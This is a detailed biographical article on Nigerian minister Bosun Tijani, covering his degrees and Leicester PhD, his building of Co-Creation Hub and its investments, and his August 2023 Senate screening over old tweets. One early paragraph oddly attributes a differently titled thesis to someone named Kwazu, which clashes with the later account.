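# Bosun Tijani: from co-founding Co-Creation Hub to Nigeria's digital economy ministry

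## Education and early career, from academic and official records

Olatunbosun "Bosun" Tijani (born 1977) is a Nigerian technology entrepreneur and government minister. In 2010 he co-founded Co-Creation Hub (CcHUB), a technology hub in the Yaba district of Lagos, and led it until 2023. That August, President Bola Tinubu appointed him Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, an office he still held in November 2026. By April 2026 he was also chairing the Council of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

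| Date | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| 1996–2002 | University of Jos, Nigeria: diploma in computer science, then a bachelor's degree in economics |
| About 2006 | International Trade Centre, Geneva |
| 2007 | Master's degree at Warwick Business School; joins PERA, a British innovation network |
| 2010 | Co-founds CcHUB with Femi Longe |
| 2013 | Executive course at Harvard Kennedy School |
| 2014 | Summer fellowship at Stanford University |
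| 2017 | Archbishop Desmond Tutu Leadership Fellowship |
| March 2023 | PhD, University of Leicester |
| August 2023 | Becomes minister |

A technology hub is an organisation that gives new technology companies workspace, training, contacts and sometimes money. The hub's contribution is hardest to measure for contacts, because founders meet useful people partly through their own efforts. Kwazu's doctoral thesis, *Network creation mechanisms in business incubators and clusters* (2022), examines how entrepreneurs in Lagos build their networks, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the shape of such networks and their effect on new companies.

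An innovation system is the set of universities, companies, investors, public bodies and rules that together let a country develop and spread new technology. People who use the term usually hold that the links between these parts matter as much as the parts themselves. A country can have good engineers and willing investors and still produce little if the two rarely meet. Hubs exist largely to bring such people together. While running one, Tijani wrote a PhD on a related problem among science teachers in African schools.

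### Degrees from Jos and Warwick

When the Senate questioned him on 5 August 2023, Tijani listed a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of Jos, a master's in information systems and management from Warwick Business School, and a doctorate from Leicester, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Ministerial nominee Bosun Tijani apologises for past tweets, justifies merit-based nomination*.

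Tijani claimed a bachelor's degree from Jos and a master's from Warwick long before he was nominated for office. Both appear in his fellow profile in *Draper Hills Summer Fellows Class of 2014*, published by Stanford University's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. Warwick Business School also counts him among its alumni in *WBS Dean Andy Locket with Nigerian Minister Bosun Tijani*. The evidence for the Jos degree comes from his own statements and from biographies that he or his staff probably supplied. Unofficial biographies date his arrival at Jos to 1996, his bachelor's degree to 2002 and his master's to 2007.

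Tijani did not mention the computer science diploma to the Senate, and his official biographies omit it. Founders Africa's *Bosun Tijani's Co-creation Hub is Solving Social Problems through Technology* includes the diploma, also from Jos. The omission is unremarkable because a diploma ranks below a degree, but it would be his only qualification in computer science itself. His degrees are in economics, the management of information systems, and how innovations spread.

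### Jobs before 2010

Before CcHUB, Tijani worked for organisations that helped companies use technology or sell research. The fullest official account is the biography that Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy published in November 2023. The biography that the ITU used in April 2026 repeats most of it word for word, so the two count as one source.

By that account, he first worked at the International Trade Centre in Geneva, a joint agency of the United Nations and the World Trade Organization that helps small firms to export. He oversaw the design and running of programmes that taught exporters in sub-Saharan Africa to use information technology for marketing abroad. He then became European Innovation Manager at PERA, where he coordinated innovation agencies from several European countries in an effort to standardise their methods for turning research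 results into products.

According to Stanford CDDRL, Tijani managed VALOR, a project funded by the European Commission to develop a Europe-wide process for commercialising knowledge. He also advised European universities on research funding and developed training courses, including one for the British Council on corporate governance for small Nigerian firms.

The Stanford profile describes Tijani as a "management consultant" with the International Trade Centre, Hewlett Packard and PERA, working on projects in more than 12 countries across Europe and Africa. The ministry's biography gives him a job title at PERA and uses the word "overseeing" for his work in Geneva, which reads more like a series of staff posts. He may have been a consultant and a staff member at different times, but the biographies do not make this clear.

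The ministry's account does not mention Tijani's job at Hewlett Packard, but Stanford and the African Leadership Institute both do. The institute's entry for him as a 2017 Tutu fellow, *'Bosun Tijani PhD*, describes his work at Hewlett Packard and the International Trade Centre as helping small African businesses to grow by using technology. The two sources make the Hewlett Packard job reasonably well established, though neither Stanford nor the institute gives dates for it.

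The details of Tijani's early jobs are less well sourced. Unofficial biographies say he launched a web-marketing programme in Ghana between March and September 2006, then took it to Uganda and Kenya. They credit him with setting up a learning centre at the African Virtual University in Kenya, a telecentre with the University of Ibadan and a small-business learning centre at Lagos Business School, all while at Hewlett Packard. They say he joined PERA in 2007 and worked there on INNOTEX, a project on innovation in technical textiles in Britain, Spain, Estonia and Denmark. The institutional biographies name none of these assignments. Founders Africa mentions the web-marketing programme, but its wording is so close to that of the other unofficial biographies that one text was probably copied from another.

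By all of these accounts, Tijani came to CcHUB with several years' experience as an intermediary on publicly funded programmes with European or international partners, and had not previously built a technology company of his own.

### Fellowships and advisory posts

After 2010 Tijani took several short courses. He told the Senate that he had attended executive programmes at Harvard Kennedy School, Stanford and the African Leadership Institute. According to unofficial biographies, the Harvard course was on innovation for economic development and took place in 2013.

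Tijani was a 2014 Draper Hills Summer Fellow at Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). Official biographies call him a fellow of the centre, but the fellowship was a programme for people already working in politics, law, government and civil society rather than a research post. His classmates included a member of Mongolia's parliament, a sitting Egyptian judge and a Brazilian police commander. He was one of two Nigerians in the class, alongside the human rights lawyer Stanley Ibe. CDDRL introduced him as the head of a "social enterprise".

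The ministry also lists three undated advisory roles: on a British committee on digital access in Africa, on a science and technology committee of the Nigerian Economic Summit Group (a private-sector policy forum), and in an expert group advising the European Commission on technology in its relations with Africa.

### The doctoral thesis

The University of Leicester awarded Tijani a PhD on 21 March 2023, five months before he took office. His thesis, *Networks and Innovation Capacity*, examines how ties among teachers in Nigeria, Kenya and Benin affect whether they take up a new classroom technology. Steve Conway and Martin Quinn supervised it in the School of Management. Official biographies list a "doctorate in Innovation and Economic Development", which describes the field; Leicester records the qualification simply as a PhD.

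The thesis is attributed to Tijani because its details closely match what is recorded about him. The ministry summarises his doctoral research in almost the same words as the opening of the thesis abstract, including the "network perspective" on innovation and its use in explaining adoption in developing countries. The university is also the same, and the thesis covers the same subject as a project in which his company took part and on which he published.

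That project was Go-Lab Goes Africa. Go-Lab is a collection of online science laboratories that European researchers built for schools. Teachers use it to create "inquiry learning spaces", lessons in which pupils investigate a question for themselves through a virtual experiment. European and African partners set out to adapt it for Nigeria, Kenya and Benin with European Commission funding. Disrupt Africa's *Nigeria's CcHub in partnership to boost STEM learning in Africa* (2017) reported that CcHUB had joined through re:learn, its education technology practice. CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, lists Co-Creation Hub Limited as a participant with an EU contribution of €278,031, or 70% of its costs. Only the Swiss university EPFL received more, by about €2,200. *Promoting and Implementing Digital STEM Education at Secondary Schools in Africa* (Gillet, Tijani and colleagues,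 2019), on which Tijani was the second of eleven authors, describes the project's strategy and first year.

In his thesis, Tijani asked why some science teachers adopted Go-Lab and inquiry-based teaching while others did not, and how much their relations with one another explained the difference. He drew his theory from three kinds of innovation system. A technological system covers everyone involved with one technology, a sectoral system everyone in one field, such as education, and a regional system everyone in one place. The three overlap in a specific group of people deciding about a specific tool, and he sought to explain the connections among those people.

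He followed 38 teachers in 9 schools across the three countries through four phases, combining quantitative and qualitative methods. He gathered relational and structural data on their networks. Relational data record who is tied to whom, such as which colleague a teacher goes to for advice. Structural data describe the shape of the whole network, such as whether a staffroom centres on one person or splits into cliques. He then compared both with when each teacher adopted Go-Lab and how they used it.

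He found that conditions in place before Go-Lab arrived influenced its adoption, including how new and innovative the system seemed to teachers and what they had been doing in class until then. His larger, conceptual claim was that viewing a network as an "innovation ecosystem" shows how its members coordinate, how practices take shape, and how much informal actors contribute, and that this makes it a better framework for judging a group's capacity to innovate.

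*Go-Lab Goes Africa*, CORDIS's report on the project's final period to December 2020, records that the partners had trained 616 educators and that 127 teachers had taught classes with the system, reaching over 4,500 students in 89 schools. That is about one teacher for every five people trained. Training did not lead directly to classroom use, but some of the gap must come from the project's design, because the partners counted classes in two organised pilots and not every trained teacher had a place in one.

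The sample limits what can be concluded from the thesis, and the number of schools limits it more than the number of teachers. Colleagues share a head teacher, a timetable and an internet connection, so their decisions aren't independent, and for many purposes the study has closer to 9 observations than 38. An even spread would mean three schools per country, which is too few to distinguish a national difference from the quirks of one school, and four or five of the teachers in each school. Four teachers form only six pairs, so one friendship would be a sixth of the possible ties among them.

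Nearly all research on social influence also has difficulty separating influence from other causes. If two teachers who often talk both adopt Go-Lab, one may have persuaded the other, they may talk because they are alike and would each have adopted it alone, or they may work in the school with the better computers. Following people over time, as Tijani did, helps with the first two explanations because it can show whether the tie came before the decision. It helps less with the third, which was a real possibility here. According to CORDIS, the problems that teachers and students reported in the second pilot were mainly slow internet and too few computers. The partners responded by producing offline versions of the labs.

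As head of a partner organisation, Tijani had access to schools and teachers that an outside doctoral student would have struggled to get. But his company was being paid to promote the product whose uptake he was studying, and teachers who knew this might have been reluctant to tell him they disliked it.

Small, close studies are a normal way to find out how a process works. The thesis covers nine schools, enough to show that staffroom relations can matter and to suggest how, but too few to establish how much they matter in Nigerian schools generally. The official biographies go much further and present the research as a guide to how African countries can organise "to strengthen their innovation ecosystems". That may be what Tijani hopes to draw from it, but a study of 38 science teachers is weak support for conclusions about national policy.

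### Researcher or professor at Wits

The records seem to conflict on Tijani's role at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg. The ITU and the ministry call him an adjunct professor at the Wits School of Governance. He had described himself to the Senate as an "Adjunct Researcher" there.

The difference in Tijani's titles is mostly a matter of timing. TheCable's *Minister-designate Bosun Tijani announces appointment as visiting professor at S'African varsity* quotes a message he posted on 11 August 2023, the Friday after the hearing, announcing that a committee had approved his application to become a Visiting Adjunct Professor at the school for three years from 1 September. He had therefore given the Senate the lower title while the higher one was still pending. The ministry's biography, written that November, used the new title without the word "visiting". An adjunct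 professorship is normally a part-time or honorary post held alongside a main job elsewhere.

The *Associates* page of Wits University's digital governance centre also lists him, but as chief executive of CcHUB, a job he left in 2023. The African Leadership Institute lists him as both minister and CcHUB chief executive. Neither entry is much use for establishing his current role.

Tijani told the Senate about another academic post, as an adjunct researcher in digital epidemiology at the Nigerian Institute of Medical Research. The later official biographies don't mention it. The term he announced as adjunct professor at Wits ended on 31 August 2026, so he no longer holds that title unless the university has renewed it.

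## Building Co-Creation Hub, from funders' statements, company announcements and interviews

Tijani and Femi Longe started Co-Creation Hub in late 2010 (accounts give either October or December) and at first had no building. From January 2011 they ran "Open Living Labs", weekend workshops at the Pan-African University in Lagos. Longe described them in *Femi Longe on Designing Tech for Social Change* (2012), a blog interview with the Institute for the Future, an American research group. Each workshop addressed one Nigerian problem. Participants suggested technical solutions, built a prototype and drafted a business model within 48 hours.

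On 19 July 2011 Omidyar Network (2011), a philanthropic investment firm, announced a grant of up to $200,000, alongside $45,000 from the Indigo Trust, a British foundation. The announcement cited two similar camps that Tijani and Longe had led that year. It described a shared workspace for 50 to 60 start-ups that would offer pre-incubation, or help for people with an idea but not yet a working company or product. The founders hoped to help create more than two dozen social ventures in two years.

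The hub opened in Yaba in September 2011, a month later than planned. By the following July, Longe counted 22 projects in development, 15 of them from the workshops. That number was close to the target, but many of the projects were probably not yet companies, because Longe wanted members to think of their work as a project before they thought of it as a business. Membership cost $200 a year, and the hub had about 500 members, of whom 70 or 80 came regularly. Even if all 500 paid in full, fees would have brought in $100,000 a year, about two-fifths of what the two funders had offered.

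### Fibre-optic cable and start-ups in Yaba

In Startup Guide's *How Bosun Tijani built Co-Creation Hub, Lagos’ tech innovation center* (2021), Tijani said Nigeria's start-up scene was "nonexistent" before CcHUB. Ogbonna's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Knowledge Transfer and Entrepreneurship in Industrial Hubs in Nigeria* (2024), draws on interviews in Yaba and describes a more gradual start. The district already had the University of Lagos and Yaba College of Technology, and private institutes had taught programming there since the early 2000s. One interviewee had started a software company in 2008 or 2009 and recruited students from both campuses. Yaba was also cheaper than the business districts about 15 km away on Lagos Island.

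Ogbonna still treats CcHUB's arrival as a turning point. It was Nigeria's first start-up incubation hub, and its success encouraged other entrepreneurs to open shared workspaces, until Yaba had more of them than any other part of Lagos. These spaces spared small firms from paying one or two years' rent in advance, as Lagos landlords usually require, and from buying their own generators to cope with the unreliable power supply.

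CcHUB's more unusual contribution was to the district's internet connection. yafri.ca's *#Yabacon* describes a plan called i-HQ for a building where technology firms could share facilities, fast broadband for the whole area, and traffic-free streets. The broadband arrived in 2013, when MainOne laid 27 km of fibre-optic cable around Yaba. According to BusinessLIVE (2019), a group anchored by CcHUB had persuaded the authorities to waive taxes for MainOne in return. BusinessDay places some of the cable along Herbert Macaulay Way, where CcHUB had its building. CcHUB's role was therefore to organise, and to lobby for MainOne, which also sponsored the hub.

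The Star's *Africa's technology hub rises in a congested Lagos neighbourhood* (2019) reported that Yaba had grown from fewer than 10 start-ups in 2013 to more than 60. The timing fits the idea that the cable helped, but other changes may have too: the share of Nigerians using the internet rose from 11.5% in 2010 to 21% in 2014, smartphones became cheaper, and the economy grew by 5–6% a year between 2011 and 2014. The start-up counts are also unreliable. Ogbonna notes that detailed figures for Yaba alone hardly exist, and that most of the prominent companies that began there later moved to more upmarket districts. A count of firms still in Yaba therefore leaves out many of the most successful ones.

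### Small stakes in very young companies

CcHUB funded ventures in stages. Ogbonna reports that it put $5,000 into each venture in pre-incubation, while the founders built a first basic product. Those that then proved their business model could get up to $25,000 for 7% of the company. In 2013 the foundation of the Nigerian banker Tony Elumelu supplied $90,000 for $5,000 awards to 20 ventures. (Twenty awards would cost $100,000, so either a figure is rounded or the hub added the rest.) According to TechCabal, CcHUB had $500,000 for the larger investments, to spend over two years from August 2014. Disrupt Africa (2015) reported that CcHUB had invested in 16 young companies by the end of 2015.

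In December 2015 the hub announced a much bigger fund, Growth Capital, for companies ready to expand. Its partners were Omidyar Network, the state-owned Bank of Industry and a Nigerian firm, Venture Garden Group. The target was 1 billion naira, then worth about $5 million, with up to 30 million naira for each company, according to Nigeria Communications Week's *CcHUB, BoI, 2 Others Launch N1Bn Fund*.

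The fund fell well short of its ₦1 billion target. Techpoint Africa's *What’s happening with the CcHUB’s ₦1 billion Growth Capital fund?* tracked the totals posted on the fund's website. By October 2016 the partners had put in ₦200 million and raised another ₦80 million, together 28% of the target, and they apparently raised nothing more before the deadline in January 2018. By October 2018 the fund had invested ₦117 million and had ₦163 million left. The naira had also fallen so far that ₦1 billion was by then worth only $2.75 million. CcHUB nonetheless lists the fund among the milestones it has "achieved", and gives the target rather than the amount raised.

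By October 2019 Growth Capital had backed six Nigerian companies, and CcHUB had invested directly in another 25. Tijani told Disrupt Africa (2019) that he was raising $60 million for a fund covering the whole continent and hoped to finish within a year. Eight months later he was still raising it. According to Techpoint Africa's *Startups need more than money*, CcHUB says it invested a total of $17.1 million from its founding to the end of 2025, so even if it raised the $60 million, most of that money had not reached start-ups by then.

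LifeBank, which delivers blood and other medical supplies to Nigerian hospitals, is an example of how the steps worked. Tijani told its story at an online event in June 2020, according to TechCabal's *Bosun Tijani*. CcHUB first invested $30,000. Growth Capital then joined other investors in a $200,000 round announced in January 2018. Techpoint Africa calculated from the fund's totals that Growth Capital put in ₦27 million, or about $75,000. CcHUB then told LifeBank's founder, Temie Giwa-Tubosun, to find her own funding, and Tijani said she "wasn't very happy" with the hub.

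He thought founders must learn to raise money because of a bad experience with another company. CcHUB had invested about the same amount in that company, and when a bank paid it millions of naira for its service, the founder kept the money as personal income. Learning to raise money probably matters here because outside investors ask to see the accounts, and a founder who answers only to a friendly hub can avoid that. Giwa's doctoral study of entrepreneurs in Lagos incubators also found that an incubator's resources do not always give a company an advantage and can become a "curse".

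CcHUB backed BudgIT, which explains government budgets to the public, for a different reason. BudgIT appeared around the time of the Arab Spring, when CcHUB was keen on government transparency. People doubted from the start that it could support itself, but Tijani valued it as an example CcHUB could show to people who did not see why technology deserved investment. It could serve that purpose without ever making a profit, whereas LifeBank had to convince investors.

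Both are among the hub's best-known successes and are not typical. By June 2020 CcHUB had invested in more than 60 start-ups. Tijani called the success rate "quite poor", which he attributed to CcHUB investing so early. Some founders who had received Elumelu's money never produced a working product. A writer for TechCabal (2015) reported seeing people "just walk away" from promising projects at the hub.

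Tijani also said that Growth Capital could now invest up to $250,000 and would take at most 7% of a company. An investment at those limits would value the company at about $3.6 million. These terms are generous to founders, but a fund would find it hard to sustain itself on them. If three out of four such investments failed, the fourth company would have to sell for about $14 million for the fund to recover its money, or more if later investors had diluted the fund's share.

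### How the hub earned its living

CcHUB needed other income, and a shrinking share of it came from renting desks. Tijani said that by 2020 about 80% of its work had moved away from shared workspace. It ran networks on subjects such as education and digital security, did research with government bodies, and advised large companies on using technology. It had close to 100 staff.

Tijani told Startup Guide that CcHUB couldn't make any money locally in its early years, so most of its revenue came from partners outside Africa, and that a "huge percentage" still came from them in 2021. That year CcHUB ran 16 programmes for 175 start-ups, including ones for Google, for the American charity Heifer International, and for Airbus with the German development agency GIZ.

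This blurs a contrast that Disrupt Africa (2019) drew between CcHUB, which "started life as a for-profit" and tried early on to cover its own costs, and Nairobi's iHub, which relied on donations. Omidyar Network had called CcHUB a non-profit in 2011. Whatever its legal form, CcHUB sold services, but often to the same kinds of foreign companies and foundations that fund charities. Tijani's explanation was that supporting start-ups alone "doesn't generate returns quickly", which is consistent with his trouble raising money for his investment fund.

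### Kigali, Nairobi and Windhoek

The hub's first office outside Nigeria was the Design Lab in Kigali, Rwanda, which it opened in February 2019 to work on product design. During the Covid-19 pandemic the lab developed systems for managing tests.

On 26 September 2019 CcHUB announced that it had bought iHub, which opened in 2010 and was the best-known technology hub in East Africa. iHub (2019) gave the price as "undisclosed" in its press release. iHub kept its name and its managing director, Nekesa Were, while Tijani became chief executive of both hubs. According to Nairametrics' *Nigeria’s CcHub acquires a major Kenyan tech centre*, he said CcHUB would pay for the deal out of a property project, a ten-storey innovation centre to replace its Lagos building. The centre was still a plan at the time, so his explanation leaves it largely unclear where the cash came from.

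iHub was not in good financial health. Its founder, Erik Hersman, told Disrupt Africa that it had made a profit until 2013 and then fallen slightly short of breaking even. In 2016 he announced that a group of local investors had put money in. In fact an American-run investment firm, Miguel Granier's Invested Development, bought the whole hub, ended free desk space and moved it to a building with twice the floor area. The move brought losses. Tijani later said that the previous owner had wanted to build a "WeWork of Africa", after the American office-rental company, and had tried to buy CcHUB too.

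For Granier, the sale was a way out of an industry in which he said most of Africa's 300 or more hubs were not sustainable. Tijani said the reason for the acquisition was that start-ups in both regions would gain knowledge and resources from across the continent (AdeO, 2019, *Bosun Tijani Speaks on Acquisition Of iHub by CcHub*).

iHub has survived and grown, though the pandemic delayed Tijani's plan to move it from desk rental into deeper technical work. Five years after the purchase it moved to a two-storey headquarters in Lavington, an expensive part of Nairobi. TechCabal's *CcHub-backed iHub opens new Nairobi HQ, eyes greater Pan-African collaboration* describes co-working areas, a centre for film and media workers, and offices for venture capital firms. Renting space evidently remains part of the business. Whether iHub makes money is harder to tell. It had never published any accounts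 before the sale, and its previous move to a bigger building had lost money.

CcHUB also has an office in Windhoek, Namibia. CcHUB (2026) lists it with Lagos, Kigali and Nairobi, and iHub adds Togo to the network.

### The education-technology accelerator

In February 2023, six months before he became minister, Tijani announced a $15 million accelerator for education technology in Nigeria and Kenya. An accelerator is a fixed-term programme that gives a group of young companies money and advice, often in return for shares. According to Techpoint Africa's *Can CcHub's $15 million accelerator programme spark an edtech revolution in Africa?*, this one was to support 72 companies over three years, with an initial $100,000 for each and help from in-house staff with matters such as product development and government relations.

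The payments total $7.2 million, a little under half the budget. The other $7.8 million is about $108,000 per company. If all of it went on staff and services, CcHUB planned to spend slightly more on helping the companies than on funding them. It hoped to raise a separate fund within two years for later investments.

Tijani expected "about half or 20-30%" of the companies to last another three or four years. A survival rate of 20-30% would leave 14 to 22 companies, at a cost of roughly $700,000 to $1 million per survivor. He presented the programme partly as an experiment to show whether technology "can truly work for education in Africa".

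CcHUB has reached the planned number. It appears to have run the accelerator as part of the Mastercard Foundation EdTech Fellowship, which the Canadian charity began in 2019 with several African hubs. The countries, award sizes and number of companies all match. CcHUB had supported 36 companies by its third annual group, and iHub's *The Mastercard Foundation EdTech Fellowship Backs 12 Early-Stage Kenyan Startups* gives another 36 for Kenya since 2023. That makes 72, the total CcHUB announced in February 2026. In July 2026 CcHUB and iHub each chose 12 more, bringing the total to 96.

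The newest companies get up to $100,000 without giving up any shares, according to CcHUB's *The Mastercard Foundation EdTech Fellowship Backs 12 Early-Stage Nigerian Startups* (2026). They are at an earlier stage than their predecessors and spend 18 months in the programme, compared with eight months for the earlier groups in Kenya. Many of the new companies serve disabled, displaced or rural learners, who are among the hardest customers to build a business on. Krista Davidson, who ran another education accelerator, Injini, warned in 2023 that most such families could not pay large subscriptions and that selling to state schools was slow. Anguche reported in July that a shortage of money was still holding Kenyan companies back (*Funding gaps stall growth of Kenya's EdTech startups*, 2026).

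The first companies joined in 2023, so it should now be possible to check Tijani's survival estimate. But the 2026 announcements give the numbers of companies supported and learners reached, not how many companies are still in business. The learner figures are also hard to reconcile. CcHUB credits all 72 companies with "over 700,000 new learners", while iHub credits its 36 Kenyan companies alone with more than 700,000. If both figures are correct, the Nigerian companies account for almost none of the learners. The two hubs may define a learner differently, or one may have reused the other's figure.

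### The case for "distributed innovation"

Tijani calls the thinking behind this expansion "distributed innovation". In his view, South Africa is the only African country close to having a full innovation system, with Kenya and Rwanda not far behind. He argues that building one in every country would take longer than Africa can wait, so founders should use what each country already has and "leverage resources from different parts of Africa". He was studying innovation systems for his PhD when he made this argument.

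His best example was raising money. He had personally invested in a Nairobi company called STEMCafe, and within two months about five other investors were ready to join. In Nigeria, he said, investors had safer and more profitable places to put their money. A Nigerian founder with the same business might do better to look for funds in Kenya.

Investment and design skills can cross a border fairly easily, but much of what a start-up depends on is local. Yaba got its cable because authorities in Nigeria waived a tax. A company selling to schools has to deal with its own country's education ministry. A design lab in Kigali also could not help with police extortion of Nigerian technology workers. Tijani led a campaign against the extortion, #StopRobbingUs, in 2019 and warned that the workers would leave the country if it continued.

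CcHUB has a mixed record of combining Nigerian and Kenyan strengths. Its largest education programme picks 12 Nigerian companies in Lagos and 12 Kenyan ones in Nairobi, which is closer to running one scheme twice. Chpter, a Kenyan company that helps businesses sell through social media, is a better example. It went through a CcHUB accelerator and later expanded to 11 countries through a deal with Flutterwave, a payments company with Nigerian roots, according to TechCabal's *CcHUB says it deployed $4.18 million in grants in 2025* (2026).

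### The hub's figures and outside research

Almost all the totals come from CcHUB or its executives, and what they count has changed over time.

| Date | What CcHUB counted | Number | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2015 | Start-ups invested in since 2012 | 16 | Disrupt Africa |
| September 2019 | Ventures incubated and supported | Over 120 | iHub |
| October 2019 | Direct and Growth Capital investments | 31 | Disrupt Africa |
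| June 2020 | Start-ups invested in | Over 60 | TechCabal |
| 2021 | Start-ups supported that year | 175 | CcHUB |
| 2025 | Ventures supported that year | 3,312 | TechCabal |

The hub is unlikely to have doubled its investments between October 2019 and June 2020, while it was still trying to raise a fund. The later figure probably includes small awards that the earlier one left out.

CcHUB, which Ojoma Ochai now runs, says it supported 3,312 ventures in 2025. It gave out $4.18 million that year, or about $1,260 per venture. If the 27 education companies it accelerated each received the full $100,000, only about $450 was left for each of the others. For most of the ventures, "support" must have meant training or advice.

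CcHUB also says its start-ups raised five dollars from outside for every dollar it put in, which would be about $21 million in 2025. But a hub tries to choose companies that look likely to attract investors, so the ratio cannot show how much the start-ups would have raised without CcHUB.

Research on other hubs gives reason for doubt. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Hubs vs. Incubators* draws on about 60 interviews with digital entrepreneurs. Most said they would have pursued their start-up without the hub, and the author concluded that hubs contributed very little directly to the creation or success of start-ups. Founders may underrate the help they received, but they have less reason than a hub to exaggerate it.

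Others have questioned whom hubs try to help. CcHUB set out to back the "ordinary young Nigerian with ideas". Jamlab's *Incubation in its current form is broken and misunderstood* reports on a 2018 meeting of African hubs that Tijani attended. There, the newsletter editor Russell Southwood presented a study that cast doubt on the focus on youth, because people with more work experience and contacts often did better. Investors Ogbonna interviewed in Lagos also said they looked for experience.

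CcHUB has at least outlasted many of its peers. Kelly and Firestone, in *How Tech Hubs are helping to Drive Economic Growth in Africa*, a World Bank paper, found that 26% of the African hubs they tracked between 2013 and 2015 had closed. They compared this favourably with a 60.6% failure rate among American communications and utility firms, but the American figure covers five years. At the same pace, more than half of the African hubs would have closed in five years.

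The Oxford interviews also leave out indirect benefits, because the questions were about a hub's direct help. A company in Yaba that never joined CcHUB could still use the fibre-optic cable, but its founder would have had little reason to credit the hub for it.

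## Nomination and Senate screening in August 2023, from the public hearing

Nigeria's president chooses the ministers, but the Senate must confirm each one. *The Constitution of the Federal Republic of Nigeria* (1999) requires at least one minister from every state. Under a 2023 amendment, a new president has sixty days from taking the oath to send in nominations, and nominees must show that they have declared their assets and debts. Senators then question the nominees in public, which Nigerians call ministerial screening, and vote. The president can assign ministries after the vote, so senators may not know which job a nominee will get.

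Tinubu took office on 29 May 2023 and sent the Senate 28 names on 27 July, a day before the deadline. Tijani's name came in a second batch of 19 on 2 August, which the constitution allows. Senators questioned him on 5 August and confirmed him two days later. On 16 August Tinubu made him Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, and he took the oath on 21 August with the other 44 new ministers, according to Channels TV's *Ministers’ Swearing-In Ceremony Holds At Presidential Villa* (2023).

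Screening is a formality for many nominees because senators let current and former legislators leave without answering questions, a custom called "bow and go". PLAC, a Nigerian group that monitors the legislature, reports in *Senate Concludes Screening of First Batch of Ministerial Nominees* (2023) that the previous Senate had begun to extend the custom to people who had never sat in parliament. At least seven of the 2023 nominees were excused this way, according to The ICIR's *Senate confirms 45 ministerial nominees, as El-Rufai, others await security clearance*. Tijani was not, largely because of what he had written on Twitter.

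### What he had posted

On 21 July 2019, Tijani wrote that Nigeria was "a bloody expensive tag to have against your name", as quoted by ITEdgeNews. According to The Republic, the post continued, "How can we fix up? I don’t pray this experience for my kids."

Two days later he criticised Tinubu, then the national leader of the governing All Progressives Congress (APC). In a reply to several people, he complained that Tinubu had "fed them that rubbish narrative with his ‘serving power a la carte’ wisdom". This apparently refers to Tinubu's remark that nobody is served power and people must fight for it. Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, reported the post when it resurfaced after the nomination. By then it had disappeared from his account, according to QED.NG's *Old tweet of ministerial nominee Bosun Tijani criticising Tinubu goes viral*.

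The post that most offended senators was written in 2021 and concerned the Senate's vetting of appointees. Tijani asked what checks senators carried out when they confirmed appointees, and wrote that until people asked the right questions "these morons will continue to take us for granted". TheCable's *Bosun Tijani apologises to senators for calling them ‘morons’* prints the text. PLAC made a similar criticism in August 2023, without the insult, pointing out that senators had screened the whole first batch without mentioning the asset declarations that the constitution had just made compulsory.

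Some of his other old posts were about Muhammadu Buhari, Tinubu's predecessor and fellow party member. Tijani had called Buhari "sick and disconnected" and described people who worked to keep him in power as dishonest, according to The ICIR's *Ministerial nominee*.

### Questions, apology and acceptance

Tijani was the second of five nominees to appear that Saturday. *Senate screens 46 of 48 ministerial nominees; postpones Keyamo, Mahmoud screening* (Umoru, 2023) is the fullest printed account and quotes his answers at length. Tijani began with a prepared statement about his degrees, CcHUB and the use of technology to raise productivity in sectors from farming to security. Senator Abdulfatai Buhari of Oyo North, an APC member, then brought up the July 2019 post. He paraphrased Tijani as saying in it that he did not "appreciate the Nigerian passport and Nigeria as a nation", and asked whether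 Tijani still believed in either.

Tijani replied that he had written it in anger after a visit to the Chinese embassy in Britain. He was organising a Google-funded fundraising tour for 15 African entrepreneurs, about eight of them Nigerian, and needed a visa for China. Embassy staff first told him the visa would take two days, then asked for his payslip and bank statements. He said that when he explained that his business was based entirely in Nigeria, an official told him he would need a special check lasting at least two weeks.

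Several outlets, including Nairametrics (2023), reported that the embassy had singled him out for his Nigerian passport. In Umoru's longer version, Tijani says that he also had a British passport and that the mention of a Nigerian business caused the delay. That fits the post better, since its complaint was about the name "Nigeria" and the part the press quoted does not mention a passport.

He also told the Senate that it had seen only a screenshot of the first part, and that in the rest he had called on Nigerians to improve the country's image so that his daughters would not have the same experience. The text in The Republic partly supports his account. It includes a question about how to "fix up" and mentions his children, but it is vaguer than his summary.

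His second explanation was about the police. He said he used to spend 30% or 40% of his time getting young people out of police stations after officers had arrested them for having laptops in their bags, with no evidence of fraud. He had already campaigned against this in 2019. He also listed things he had done for the country, including hosting Mark Zuckerberg and, a few weeks before the hearing, Bill Gates. He said every CcHUB office abroad had an artwork in its lobby that included the Nigerian flag.

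Simon Mwadkwon, the Senate minority leader and a member of the opposition People's Democratic Party, then read out the "morons" post and asked whether Tijani had written it. So the two hostile questions came from both sides of the chamber. The senators who came to his defence were all from the APC:

- Ishaku Abbo of Adamawa North said the post came from a mixture of frustration and love for Nigeria.
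- Solomon Adeola of Ogun West, from Tijani's home state, told him off but asked colleagues to forgive his "youthful exuberance". (Tijani had been in his forties when he wrote both posts.)
- Opeyemi Bamidele, the majority leader, called him an "EndSARS protester", after the October 2020 protests against police brutality. Bamidele said his own daughter had joined them, and that Tijani had been trying to speak for his generation.

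The Senate President, Godswill Akpabio, asked Tijani to apologise. Tijani said he had been raised not to disrespect his elders, and that his father would have been proud of the passion behind the posts but not of the posts themselves. He apologised to everyone in the room and to any Nigerian he had offended, "for everything I've said". Akpabio accepted on the Senate's behalf, told him that office would be "a higher platform" for improving Nigeria's image, and asked him to take a bow. Tijani had already answered questions, so the bow here was just the usual way to end a session.

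The reports differ on the order of events. Nigerian Tribune reports that the "morons" post came up first, and Umoru puts the explanation and the apology in one speech before Mwadkwon's question. TheCable puts the apology at the end, after Akpabio asked for it, which seems more likely.

None of these accounts mentions a question to Tijani about technology policy. Senators asked other nominees that day about their fields, but the portfolios were still undecided, so they were partly guessing which subjects would be relevant. They asked Lola Ade-John, an information technology specialist, about bank fraud, and she became tourism minister. Isiak Salako, a doctor, discussed hospitals and immunisation and went to the environment ministry.

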